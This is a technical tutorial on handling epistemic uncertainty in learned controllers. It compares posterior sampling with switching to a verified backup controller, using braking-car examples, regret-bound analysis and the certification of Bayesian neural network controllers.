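# Using epistemic uncertainty to hand control to a safe backup controller instead of sampling actions

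## Two ways for a controller to act on its own doubt

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system, which engineers call the plant. The plant includes the motors, valves or brakes that carry out the controller's commands. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, adjusts the throttle and measures again. Each measurement depends on the previous command, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. If x is the plant's current state (such as its position and speed), π is the rule that turns a state into a command, and f describes how the plant responds, then the next state is f(x, π(x)).

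In many recent systems π is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on examples or by trial and error. Networks can control plants for which nobody has managed to write a good rule by hand. But nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do in an unfamiliar state, and a test run covers only the states it visits.

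Safety-critical uses therefore call for a certificate, a mathematical argument that controller and plant together meet a safety requirement under stated assumptions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces its verification software with a classic ingredient of such certificates, the Lyapunov function. This is a kind of energy V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, so that V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x), where π is the controller and f gives the plant's next state. If the inequality holds throughout a region around the target, a plant that starts close enough will settle at the target. Because tests can check the inequality only at single points, the software computes bounds that hold over whole boxes of states, and splits a box whenever the bound is too loose to show whether the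 inequality holds.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) constructs a certificate for a real task, using a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. An automated verifier checks that, for any permitted concentration in the blood, that concentration plus the peak the proposed dose would add stays within the limit. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, then shows that a network with this property never takes the patient over the limit, however many doses follow. This second step relies on a model of the patient that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that each dose reaches its peak before the next one is given. If a patient's body clears the drug more slowly than the model allows, the proof no longer applies, even though the network is unchanged.

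### Doubt that data can remove, and doubt that they cannot

When the plant may differ from the model, the right response depends on the kind of doubt. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates two kinds with an unfamiliar coin. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you could not predict the next toss. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that more data would not remove. After a handful of tosses, you would also be unsure whether the coin is fair, but a thousand more would largely resolve that doubt. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it.

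The distinction is less clean than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that whether uncertainty is "reducible" depends on what one holds fixed, since an extra measurement can make apparent randomness predictable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have used the two terms for so many different quantities that the distinction has become incoherent. It is still useful for control because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman also note, an agent that can decline, delay or gather more information cannot ignore where its uncertainty comes from, though one that must decide immediately perhaps can.

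To use epistemic uncertainty, a controller needs some representation of it. The standard representation is the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown quantities given the data. For the coin, it is a curve over possible biases that narrows as the tosses accumulate. For a neural network, the unknown quantities are the weights, and a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network as the controller in a feedback loop. An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. It consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper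 and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble in which every member predicts both the plant's next state and how noisy that state will be. The predicted noise represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread among the members' predictions represents epistemic uncertainty.

### Sampling and fallback

Given a posterior or an ensemble, one option is to act on a guess drawn from it. This is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling:

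1. Update the posterior with the data so far.
2. Draw one model of the plant from it, or one set of weights from a Bayesian neural network.
3. Act for a while as if the draw were correct.
4. Go back to step 1.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) defines the method in these terms, for an agent that draws a new sample in every period. In control, the "for a while" in step 3 matters because frequent changes of controller can make the state grow, even when each controller would stabilise the plant if left alone. Kargin, Lale and colleagues (2022), in *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a linear plant with unknown coefficients. Their algorithm estimates the coefficients, shifts the estimate at random by an amount that reflects the remaining uncertainty, and computes the best controller for the shifted model. It keeps that controller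 for a fixed number of steps to avoid such growth. Kargin, Lale and colleagues judge the algorithm by its regret, the performance lost while learning compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start.

The alternative is fallback. It needs a main controller, capable but unverified, and a backup controller, simpler and with a safety proof that holds on a stated set of states:

1. Compute an uncertainty score for the present situation.
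2. Compare it with a threshold.
3. Below the threshold, run the main controller; otherwise run the backup.
4. Repeat at the next time step.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the wider family of such arrangements, in which a separate mechanism overrides the main controller when safety requires it. The safety proof need not depend on how the main controller works, so an engineer can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof. The override must come early enough for the backup to keep the system safe. In the paper's example, a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no backup can prevent the crash.

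In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to a robot that handles vials in a chemistry laboratory. They trained up to fifteen networks and used the variance of the networks' proposed movements as the score. They set the threshold from the variances seen in successful runs, and a rule-based controller took over when the variance stayed high for several steps. In simulation, with five networks, the success rate at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere rose from 63.7% to 98.3%. For the harder task of inserting a vial into a rack, the success rate with fifteen networks rose from 42% to 68%. But handing over did not reduce safety violations in the insertion task as it did in other tasks. Some vials ended up badly seated without raising the score above the threshold, and by then the backup could not always correct them. In the lifting task, the handover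 sometimes came at a bad moment and the backup itself tipped the object over. Jones and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee the elimination of all violations. Their backup is a reliable set of rules, but nobody has proved from which states it keeps the vial upright.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies the same switch to an electricity network, with a backup that comes closer to being provably safe. When the epistemic score of the learned controller's proposed action reaches the threshold, an optimiser computes the cheapest action that respects the modelled limits of the grid. However, the constraints cover only one time step, and a safety proof must also cover the steps after it.

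A simpler alternative to both designs is to act on the average estimate and ignore the doubt, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, call it the simplest and most widely used policy for problems of this kind. It is exactly optimal for a linear plant with known dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, where only the present state is in doubt. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts an older theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse that explains why. In linear-quadratic problems, acting on the estimate is optimal if the commands do not affect the size of the estimation error. (Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample.) When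 the plant's response to commands is itself unknown, the commands do affect the error, so the theorem no longer guarantees that acting on the average estimate is optimal.

### Caution and probing

In 1960 and 1961, the control theorist Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for the problem of choosing commands that both steer the plant and reveal how it works. Unlike a controller that acts only on its average estimate, an ideal dual controller is cautious, giving up some performance because it might be wrong, and it probes, acting partly in order to learn. Caution and probing can conflict, as a small example in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) shows.

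Suppose the next state is x + bu plus noise, where x is the current state, u is the command, and b, the strength of the plant's response, is unknown with mean μ and variance σ². The controller should bring the state to zero without large commands, so the cost is the square of the next state plus the square of u. Treating b as equal to its mean gives u = −μx/(1 + μ²), which does not depend on σ². A cautious rule instead minimises the expected cost over all plausible values of b, which gives u = −μx/(1 + μ² + σ²), so the command gets smaller as the uncertainty grows. With x = 1, μ = 1 and σ² = 8, the command is −0.5 under the first rule and −0.1 under the cautious one.

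The bolder command reduces the uncertainty about b more than the cautious one. With noise of variance 1, the variance of b after one step is σ²/(1 + σ²u²), so the bolder command cuts it from 8 to 2.7 and the cautious one only to 7.4. At σ² = 98, the cautious command shrinks to −0.01 and the variance falls only from 98 to 97. Klenske and Hennig use the traditional name "turn-off phenomenon" for this effect, in which high uncertainty makes the controller act so little that the uncertainty stays high.

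An exact dual controller would weigh the risk of a bold command against the value of the information gained, over all future steps, but that calculation is intractable for most plants. Sampling actions is a simpler way to gain information, and switching to a backup controller is a simpler way to limit risk.

Sampling a model from the posterior mainly serves to probe the plant. While the posterior is wide, the draws differ, so the data come from a range of commands. As the posterior narrows, the draws converge on the average estimate and the experimentation fades. Randomness of this general kind has some theoretical support. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) solved a version of the problem in which disturbances and unknown coefficients take their worst possible values. The optimal controller adds a random term to its commands until it has sufficient data, then becomes a deterministic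 certainty-equivalent controller. A Thompson sampler, however, does not calculate what its commands will reveal. Klenske and Hennig consider that tolerable when the task restarts repeatedly under the same conditions, but worrying in a single continuing run, where nothing returns the plant to a familiar state after a bad guess. Sampling also doesn't make the controller cautious, because an optimistic draw leads to a bolder command than the average estimate would.

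Fallback is mainly a cautious strategy that gives up the main controller's performance wherever the uncertainty score is high. Because the backup then behaves as it always does, the uncertainty that caused the handover may persist, much as in the turn-off phenomenon.

### A car and a stopped obstacle

We can compare the designs numerically using the example of a car that may at any moment find a stopped obstacle 50 m ahead. If the car brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a, it stops within v²/(2a) metres, so its speed is safe, ignoring reaction time, if v² is at most 100a. The value of a depends on this car's tyres and brakes and on this road, and nobody has measured it well. The posterior for a is a normal distribution with mean 6 m/s² and standard deviation 1 m/s².

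The average estimate of a allows a speed of √600, or 24.5 m/s (88 km/h). A sampling controller draws a value of a and drives at the speed that value allows, which is 22.4 m/s for a draw of 5 and 26.5 m/s for a draw of 7. The backup controller holds the car to 17.3 m/s (62 km/h), which is provably safe for any a of at least 3. A fallback controller chooses between this speed and the main controller's according to how wide the posterior is. If a is actually 5, a car that starts braking for the obstacle at 24.5 m/s hits it at 10 m/s.

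The doubt here is epistemic, so the car could reduce it by trying its brakes. Suppose it can measure its deceleration with an error of standard deviation 1 m/s². If we take braking effort as the command in the variance formula above, one full-force test stop cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5, while a touch of the pedal at a tenth of full force cuts it only to 0.99. Braking hard enough to reduce the variance much annoys the passengers.

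How fast the car may go also depends on what "safe" has to mean. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write a safety requirement as a quantity c that must not exceed zero, here c = v² − 100a, and rank guarantees by strength. The strongest demands that c stay at or below zero at every step of every run. A weaker one demands it with a stated probability. The weakest only encourages safety, for instance by limiting the expected total of c over a run. Applied to a single encounter, with the limit on the expected total set at zero, they give these speeds:

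| Guarantee | What it requires of the speed | Highest speed | Chance of not stopping in time, by the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every run | v² ≤ 100a for every a of at least 3 | 17.3 m/s | 0.13% |
| Safe with probability 99% | v² ≤ 100a for all but the worst 1% of values | 19.2 m/s | 1% |
| Safe on average | v² ≤ 100 times the mean of a | 24.5 m/s | 50% |

Requiring safety only on average permits the same speed as using the average estimate, and that speed is too fast half the time. Good brakes offset bad ones in the average, but this doesn't help a car with bad brakes. The stricter guarantee, safety in "every run", covers only runs in which its assumption holds. The posterior leaves a 0.13% chance that a is below 3, and the proof does not apply in that case.

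The doubt about a is epistemic, since a is a fixed property of this car on this road. At 19.2 m/s, there is therefore a 99% chance that the car stops in time at every encounter and a 1% chance that it fails at every one, unless something makes it slow down after the first. If a instead varied at random from one stop to the next, about one encounter in a hundred would end in a collision, and the chance of getting through a thousand encounters unharmed would be about 0.004%.

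## Work out what sampling from the posterior gives and costs

Posterior sampling began as a way to choose between two treatments. In 1933 William Thompson proposed giving each treatment with a probability equal to the probability, on the evidence so far, that it was the better one. One way to do this is to draw a success rate for each treatment from its posterior and give the treatment with the higher draw. In 2000 Strens extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, and in 2013 Osband and colleagues proved bounds on the method's regret (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*).

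Flynn and colleagues analyse a version in which the unknown is the function f that gives the plant's next state. The prior over f is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that narrows near past measurements and stays wide far from them. Learning proceeds in episodes of H steps, each of which starts afresh. The algorithm makes one draw per episode and keeps the resulting controller for all H steps.

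This procedure experiments without an explicit instruction to do so. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020) explain in *Bayesian model predictive control* that this happens because the draw selects each controller with the current probability that it is the best one. The experiments therefore fade as the posterior narrows, and the engineer has no exploration setting to tune. The method also takes little computation. Fan and Ming (2021) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* that sampling solves only one model per episode, whereas optimism, the main alternative, searches all plausible models for the one with the best predicted performance.

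### Why the regret stays small

The regret bounds rely on the fact that, given the data so far, the true plant and the sampled plant have the same probability distribution. This is because the posterior is the distribution of the true plant given that data, and the sample is drawn from the posterior.

Write V(π, M) for the reward that controller π is expected to earn in plant M over one episode. Let M* be the true plant and π* its best controller, and let M′ be the sampled plant and π′ its best controller. The regret of the episode is V(π*, M*) − V(π′, M*). Nobody can compute the first term, since M* is unknown. But M* and M′ have the same distribution, so V(π*, M*) and V(π′, M′) have the same expected value, and one can replace the other. The expected regret is therefore the expected value of

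V(π′, M′) − V(π′, M*),

which is the reward that the sampled model predicts for its own controller, minus the reward that this controller earns in the real plant. In other words, regret is a prediction error, and the controller collects data in just the places where the prediction matters.

To turn this into a regret bound, Flynn and colleagues first show that the prediction error is at most a constant times the sum of the model's one-step errors along the trajectory, plus a term that grows as the square root of the number of steps. The one-step errors depend on how wide the posterior is at the states visited, and each visit to a state narrows the posterior there. After T steps the total regret is of order H√(γT), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how much can be learned about the plant from the data. For smooth plants γ grows slowly. If γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many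 steps would increase the total regret only tenfold.

Earlier bounds were looser, and some grew exponentially with the episode length H. Fan and Ming then proved one that grows only as H to the power 3/2, for plants linear in a fixed set of features. Flynn and colleagues also had to handle noise that could in principle push the state anywhere. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, all visited states lie within a ball whose radius grows only as the square root of log T. This result holds for any algorithm, and with four state and command dimensions and unit variances the radius is more than 500 times the standard deviation of the noise, so it has little to do with safety.

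Average regret per period may not fall to zero if the algorithm can choose only from a restricted family of controllers. In *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025), the bound on this regret approaches a constant that reflects how far the best controller in the family falls short of the best one overall.

### Half of the draws are too high

The same fact that keeps regret small does harm at a safety limit. In the example of the car and the stopped obstacle, the posterior for the deceleration a has mean 6 m/s² and standard deviation s. The car draws a value a′ from this posterior and drives at √(100a′), so it fails to stop in time whenever a′ exceeds a. Given the data, a and a′ are independent and normal with the same mean and standard deviation. Their difference a′ − a is therefore normal with mean zero and standard deviation √2·s, so the car fails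 to stop in time half of the time, however small s is.

More data reduces only the size of the excess. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation d has an expected positive part of d/√(2π). Here d = s√2, so the expected excess is s/√π, which is 0.56 m/s² at s = 1 and 0.17 m/s² at s = 0.3. The car would reach s = 0.3 after about ten full-force test stops.

Suppose the car instead plans with 80% of the sampled value, which makes it about 11% slower. Its choice is then unsafe when 0.8a′ − a is positive. This quantity has mean −0.2 × 6 = −1.2 and variance 0.64s² + s² = 1.64s². At s = 1, zero lies 0.94 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of an unsafe choice is 17%. At s = 0.3, zero lies 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is about 0.1%.

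| Standard deviation of a | Unsafe choices with the full draw | Expected excess with the full draw | Unsafe choices with 80% of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 50% | 0.56 m/s² | 17% |
| 0.3 m/s² | 50% | 0.17 m/s² | 0.1% |

These figures are averages over the posterior for a. If the car has a = 5 and the posterior is still at its starting width, the full draw is too high 84% of the time. Scaling the draw to 80% reduces that to 40%.

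Crash severity also falls more slowly than the excess, because the car hits the obstacle at √(100(a′ − a)) m/s. When a choice is unsafe, the excess averages twice the figure in the table. An excess of that size gives an impact speed of 10.6 m/s at s = 1 and 5.8 m/s at s = 0.3.

Over a longer run, low regret can occur alongside frequent violations. Suppose the car meets the obstacle repeatedly and each stop provides one measurement of a. Before encounter n, the standard deviation is 1/√n. The expected excesses then add up to 10.5 m/s² over 100 encounters and 112 m/s² over 10,000, which matches the square-root growth of the regret bounds. The expected number of unsafe choices rises from 50 to 5,000. With the 80% rule, that number levels off at about 0.4, and more than half of it comes from the first two encounters.

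### A margin and a penalty

In *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020) add such a margin to model predictive control, a common industrial control method. At every time step, the controller measures the state, uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of commands, and applies only the first. The Bayesian version draws one set of model parameters at the start of each episode and uses it for every plan in that episode.

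Write the safety limit as g(x) ≤ 1. The planner has to satisfy the tighter limit g(x) ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is at least as large for later steps of the plan as for earlier ones. Noise or a bad draw can make even the tighter limit impossible to meet, so the planner may exceed it by an amount ρ if it pays a penalty c₁ρ + c₂ρ². Wabersich and Zeilinger use this penalty to convert a bound on regret into a bound on the number of unsafe episodes:

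1. Let δ₀ be the smallest margin. A state that breaks the real limit exceeds the tighter one by more than δ₀, so it costs more than c₁δ₀.
2. Over an episode of T steps with rewards between −c and c, no controller can earn more than 2Tc above another. The engineer sets c₁ to at least (2Tc + k)/δ₀ for some positive number k.
3. Whatever reward an unsafe episode gains by breaking the limit, it then still has a regret of at least k.
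4. The number of unsafe episodes is therefore at most the cumulative regret divided by k, rounded up.

For linear plants, the regret bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes. If the bound allows 20 unsafe episodes in the first 100, it allows 40 in the first 400, so the share falls from 20% to 10%.

Regret is measured against the same planner using the true parameters, and step 3 works only if that planner meets the tightened limits itself. If it also incurred penalties, an unsafe episode might show little regret. An engineer who does not know the true parameters cannot check this directly, although simulations with many plausible parameters would give some idea. "Unsafe" here means a violation in expectation over the noise and the starting states, so a single gust that pushes a drone over the limit does not count.

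The engineer also cannot make the bound as small as desired by raising the penalty. A heavier penalty allows a larger k, but it also makes the future reward more sensitive to small errors in the predicted state, which increases the regret bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this sensitivity is finite for linear plants with linear or strictly concave quadratic rewards and limits made of flat faces. For nonlinear plants, they need conditions that they describe as difficult to verify. Where these conditions fail, a tiny change in the state can make the planner switch from one locally best plan to another.

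The method was tested in two simulations, each run 100 times. The first simulated a grid of 100 cooling units, each of which also warmed or cooled its neighbours. The controller had to keep every temperature below a threshold with as little energy as possible. The efficiency of the newer units was known, while that of the older units was uncertain and lower on average. A controller that plans with the average estimate tends to avoid the older units, so it may never discover that some of them are efficient. The sampling controller cut cumulative regret by almost 50% compared with the average-estimate controller, and neither violated a constraint.

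In the second simulation, a drone searched for the position that would yield the most information in strong winds that varied with altitude. It had to stay above a minimum altitude and within a maximum range. The sampling controller violated these constraints more than the average-estimate controller in the early episodes. Later it became safe and its cumulative regret levelled off, while that of the average-estimate controller kept growing. Sampling suits the cooling units better because a wrong guess about their efficiency wastes some energy but overheats nothing, whereas a wrong guess about the wind affects the drone's position, which is what the limits apply to.

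### Linear plants and the need to hold a draw

The argument from equal distributions treats the true plant as a random draw from a known prior. Someone flying one particular aircraft may prefer a bound that holds for every plant in some permitted set. Such a bound needs a different proof, which for linear plants with quadratic costs relies on optimistic draws. A draw is optimistic if the sampled plant has a lower optimal cost than the real one. If optimistic draws are frequent enough, the proof can also bound the regret of the other steps.

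Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, found that the algorithm has to draw models often to get enough optimistic ones, but every change of controller adds regret. Their best compromise gave regret of order T^(2/3), and only for plants with one state variable and one command. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the √T that optimistic search achieves is 1,000. A year later they reached √T for the same kind of plant by drawing a new model at every step.

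Kargin and colleagues proved the √T rate for plants of any dimension. They show that in a long run, at least about 16% of the draws after an initial phase are optimistic. In the braking example, an optimistic draw overestimates the car's brakes, so the proof relies on the kind of draw that is unsafe there.

Their algorithm adds three things to plain sampling so that it doesn't need a controller known in advance to stabilise the plant. First, it rejects any draw outside a set of plausible plants and draws again, just as one could truncate the distribution over a neural network's weights. The set contains only plants that have bounded coefficients and that some controller of limited strength can stabilise at or above a minimum speed.

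Second, it adds random noise to every command during the initial phase. Sampled controllers alone may leave some directions of the state unexplored, and an instability in those directions can go undetected. Kargin and colleagues prove that after this phase every sampled controller stabilises the true plant, with high probability. Before that, the state can grow large. Their bound on it is of order (n + d)^(n + d) for n state variables and d commands, which is about 47,000 for four state variables and two commands.

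The third addition is the fixed holding time. A made-up plant with two state variables, p and q, shows why it is necessary. Under controller A, the next p is 0.5p + 2q and the next q is 0.5q. Controller B does the same with p and q swapped. Each controller alone brings the state to zero, though it can first let one variable grow. If the plant starts at p = 1 and q = 0 and the controllers alternate at every step, beginning with B, p is 4.25 after two steps and 19 after four. It grows because each controller builds up the variable that the other then amplifies. If each controller instead runs for five steps before the switch, p is 0.39 after ten steps.

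The general argument is similar. In the long run, a sampled controller multiplies the size of the state by at most 1 − γ/2 per step, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. But it may first enlarge the state by a factor of up to √2κ, where κ describes the worst plausible plant. Kargin and colleagues therefore hold each controller for (2/γ)·log(2√2κ) steps, which is long enough to cancel the initial growth and halve the state before the next draw.

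With these additions, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 10δ for a chosen δ. The factor multiplying √T is again (n + d)^(n + d) in general, but it grows only polynomially with the dimensions if the optimal controller never reduces the state to zero along any direction in a single step.

Kargin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight, with 200 runs of 200 steps. The average regret was 4.58 × 10⁷ over all runs but 1.43 × 10⁵ over the best 95%, so the ten worst runs account for more than 99% of the total. The largest deviation of the state in a run averaged 107 over the best 95% and about 22,000 over the ten worst, a level at which no real aircraft would still follow a linear model.

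An earlier sampling method by Abeille and Lazaric did far worse, with an average regret of 5.6 × 10¹¹. StabL, an optimistic algorithm that needs much more computation, did best, with an average of 1.34 × 10⁴. So an algorithm can learn to fly this model from scratch without such extreme runs, and a good part of the danger seems to come from sampling from the posterior.

### What a regret bound leaves open in a single run

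The 747 results are compatible with a good regret bound. A bound on Bayesian regret, as Fan and Ming define it, limits the average regret over the noise, the algorithm's own draws and plants drawn from the prior. If that average is at most B, at most one run in a hundred can have a regret above 100B, but the bound doesn't rule out that one run. The bound of Kargin and colleagues is stronger because it holds for a fixed plant with high probability, but it doesn't limit the regret in a share 10δ of the runs.

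Even for a typical run, total regret does not determine how the losses are spread across encounters. A regret of 100 over 10,000 encounters could be a loss of 0.01 each time or a single loss of 100. In Bayesian model predictive control, low regret implies safety only because the penalty is designed to give every unsafe episode a large loss.

The constants matter as well. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) restates the 2013 bound of Osband and colleagues for problems with finitely many states and actions. For a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about three million episodes. Practical performance is often much better than this, but an engineer can't use the theorem to predict what will happen in the first hundred episodes.

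### Draws with constraints

Several researchers have tried to build safety into sampling, but a sampled model may have no safe controller even when the real plant has one. Methods that use a confidence set, a range of models that contains the true one with high probability, avoid this problem because the real plant is among the candidates. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) therefore makes the stricter assumption, for its sampling method, that some controller is safe in the real plant by a wide enough margin to remain safe, by a smaller margin, in the sampled model.

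*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) studies a simpler setting without dynamics, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and both the reward and the constraints are unknown linear functions of it. It measures safety by adding up only the violations, so a very cautious round cannot make up for an unsafe one. Without a known safe action, either total regret or total violation must grow at least as fast as √T over T rounds under any algorithm. Given a known safe action, the paper's algorithm avoids all violations with high probability. The algorithm is a simple case of sampling behind a safety check. It computes an action from the sampled model, then moves it towards the safe action until the result is safe under every model in the confidence set.

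In the braking example, with 17.3 m/s as the known safe speed, such a rule would reduce a proposed 24.5 m/s to the 19.2 m/s that the 99% requirement allows. All of the safety comes from the known action and the confidence set, not from the posterior sample. The rule increases regret by a factor that grows with the reward lost by taking the safe action and shrinks as that action gets further from the limit.

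Another way is to draw many models and require one plan to be safe in all of them. In the braking example, given the data, the true deceleration and M independent draws are M + 1 values from the same distribution. For any continuous posterior, each is equally likely to be the lowest. A car that plans with its lowest draw is unsafe only if the true value is lower, which has probability 1/(M + 1). This is 50% with one draw and 1% with 99. The lowest of 99 draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. That gives a speed of about 18.7 m/s at s = 1 and 22.9 m/s at s = 0.3, so the car speeds up as it learns.

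How the controller uses its draws matters more than how many it takes. In another of Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithms, which needs no known safe action, the agent draws several models and acts on the one with the highest predicted reward. With nine draws, a car that did this would be unsafe 90% of the time.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the cautious version to whole trajectories. The method draws M models from a Gaussian-process prior and, as data arrive, clips each one to the range still consistent with the data. The next episode's controller must keep its expected total cost below a tightened limit in every model. If at least one model is close to the real plant, the tightening covers the difference between them. The paper proves that the real expected cost then stays within the original limit in every episode, with probability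 at least 1 − 2δ.

The proof requires very many draws. If a single draw has probability p of being close enough, M draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^M, and p can shrink exponentially with the number of state variables. If the lower bound on p includes a factor of e^(−5) for each state variable, holding δ to 1% takes about 100,000 draws with two state variables and more than two billion with four. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer draws were enough in practice, but then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the controller. They also assume the engineer starts with a controller that is safe, with some margin, in every plant the prior allows.

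In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a cart, their method stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that applied the constraint only to the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. They then replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and drove a remote-controlled race car around a stack of tyres, with 60 commands per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Starting from recorded drives, the car improved on its initial controller and stayed within the limit in three repetitions, while the average-model version again had higher costs during training.

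This design loses the automatic exploration that made sampling attractive, because all the draws now restrict a single plan and chance no longer selects the controller. Vignola and colleagues have to restore exploration with a separate rule that the planned trajectory must pass through enough uncertainty to be informative. Learning stops when no safe plan can satisfy this rule. Their guarantee also concerns the expected total cost of an episode, so it does not rule out a collision in any particular episode. They leave constraints that hold at every state, and plants that cannot be reset between episodes, to future work.

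## Find out whether a sampled controller can be certified

A controller that keeps redrawing its weights from a Gaussian posterior cannot be safe in every run unless every command it could give is safe. The last layer of a neural network adds a number, the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the bias has a normal distribution, so does the output for any fixed values of the other weights, and a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval, however far from the mean. Lechner and colleagues conclude that Bayesian neural networks are "usually unsafe by default". Capping the command at what the motors can deliver doesn't help much, because the network can still produce any command below the cap.

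Even if the chance of a bad draw is tiny, the risk accumulates over repeated draws. Suppose one draw in a million gives an unsafe command and the controller draws ten times a second. An hour contains 36,000 draws, so the chance of at least one unsafe command is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^36,000, or about 3.5%. Over a day it is 58%. Holding each draw for longer reduces the number of draws, but a bad draw then stays in effect longer.

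Earlier methods estimated a Bayesian network's probability of safety from samples. Lechner and colleagues object that a 99.9% guarantee is not enough for a vehicle built in the millions, and that a simulated run always ends after a finite time. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) raise a related objection to SPoRt, a recent method whose bound on the probability of a violation grows with episode length until it is vacuous. In the example above, summing the risk of each step gives a bound of 100% after 28 hours.

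### A box of safe weights

Lechner and colleagues address this by forbidding the extreme draws. They restrict each weight to the interval from μ − ε to μ + ε, where μ is the weight's mean. Together the intervals form a box in weight space. The researchers then try to prove that no sequence of draws from this box can lead to an unsafe state.

The proof has to cover infinitely many networks at once. For example, a neuron might receive the values 2 and 3 from the previous layer, through weights with means 1 and −1, plus a bias with mean 0. At the means, its input is −1. If each weight and the bias can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the input can be anything from −1.6 to −0.4, because 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. A solver can therefore replace the unknown weights with the constraint that the neuron's input lies in this range, whose ends are linear functions of the incoming values.

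This works because the networks use ReLU neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero and so never output a negative value. The network's own inputs can be negative, so the encoding splits each into a positive and a negative part. Lechner and colleagues prove that the encoding is exact, meaning that the constraints have a solution if and only if some network in the box gives an unsafe output.

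To cover unlimited time, they look for an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. It must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. For every state x in the set and every weight vector w in the box, the next state f(x, π_w(x)) must be in the set. Other tools bound the reachable states one step at a time, but Sirman and colleagues point out that the approximation errors of these tools compound, which limits them to finite horizons.

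Nobody knows a suitable set in advance, so a second neural network g, with fixed weights, learns one. The set consists of the states where g(x) is at least zero.

1. Train g to be positive on sampled starting states and negative on sampled unsafe states.
2. Ask a solver for a state in the set and weights in the box that together lead out of the set.
3. Ask it also for a starting state outside the set, or an unsafe state inside.
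4. If the solver finds such a counterexample, add it to the training data, retrain g and return to step 2.
5. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, the proof is complete. Widen the box and try again, until the search fails or runs out of time.

At run time, the controller rejects any draw of weights outside the largest certified box. It can redraw at every step, because any weights in the box keep the next state in the set. Unlike Kargin and colleagues' algorithm, it doesn't need to hold each draw for a fixed time.

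Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three simulated plants: an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum, and a task in which an agent had to dodge an approaching intruder. Each controller had 16 hidden neurons. For each plant, they tested one controller with random weights only in its output layer and another with random weights in all layers. The table gives the largest certified box, as a multiple of each weight's standard deviation, and the run time. For the last column, they also trained g on randomly chosen states labelled by simulation.

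| Plant | Random weights | Starting and unsafe states only | With simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Output layer | 1.5 (569 s) | 2 (760 s) |
| Linear system | All layers | 0.5 (6 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
| Pendulum | Output layer | 2 (220 s) | 2 (40 s) |
| Pendulum | All layers | 0.2 (1,729 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | Output layer | Failed | 2 (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | All layers | Failed | 1.5 (225 s) |

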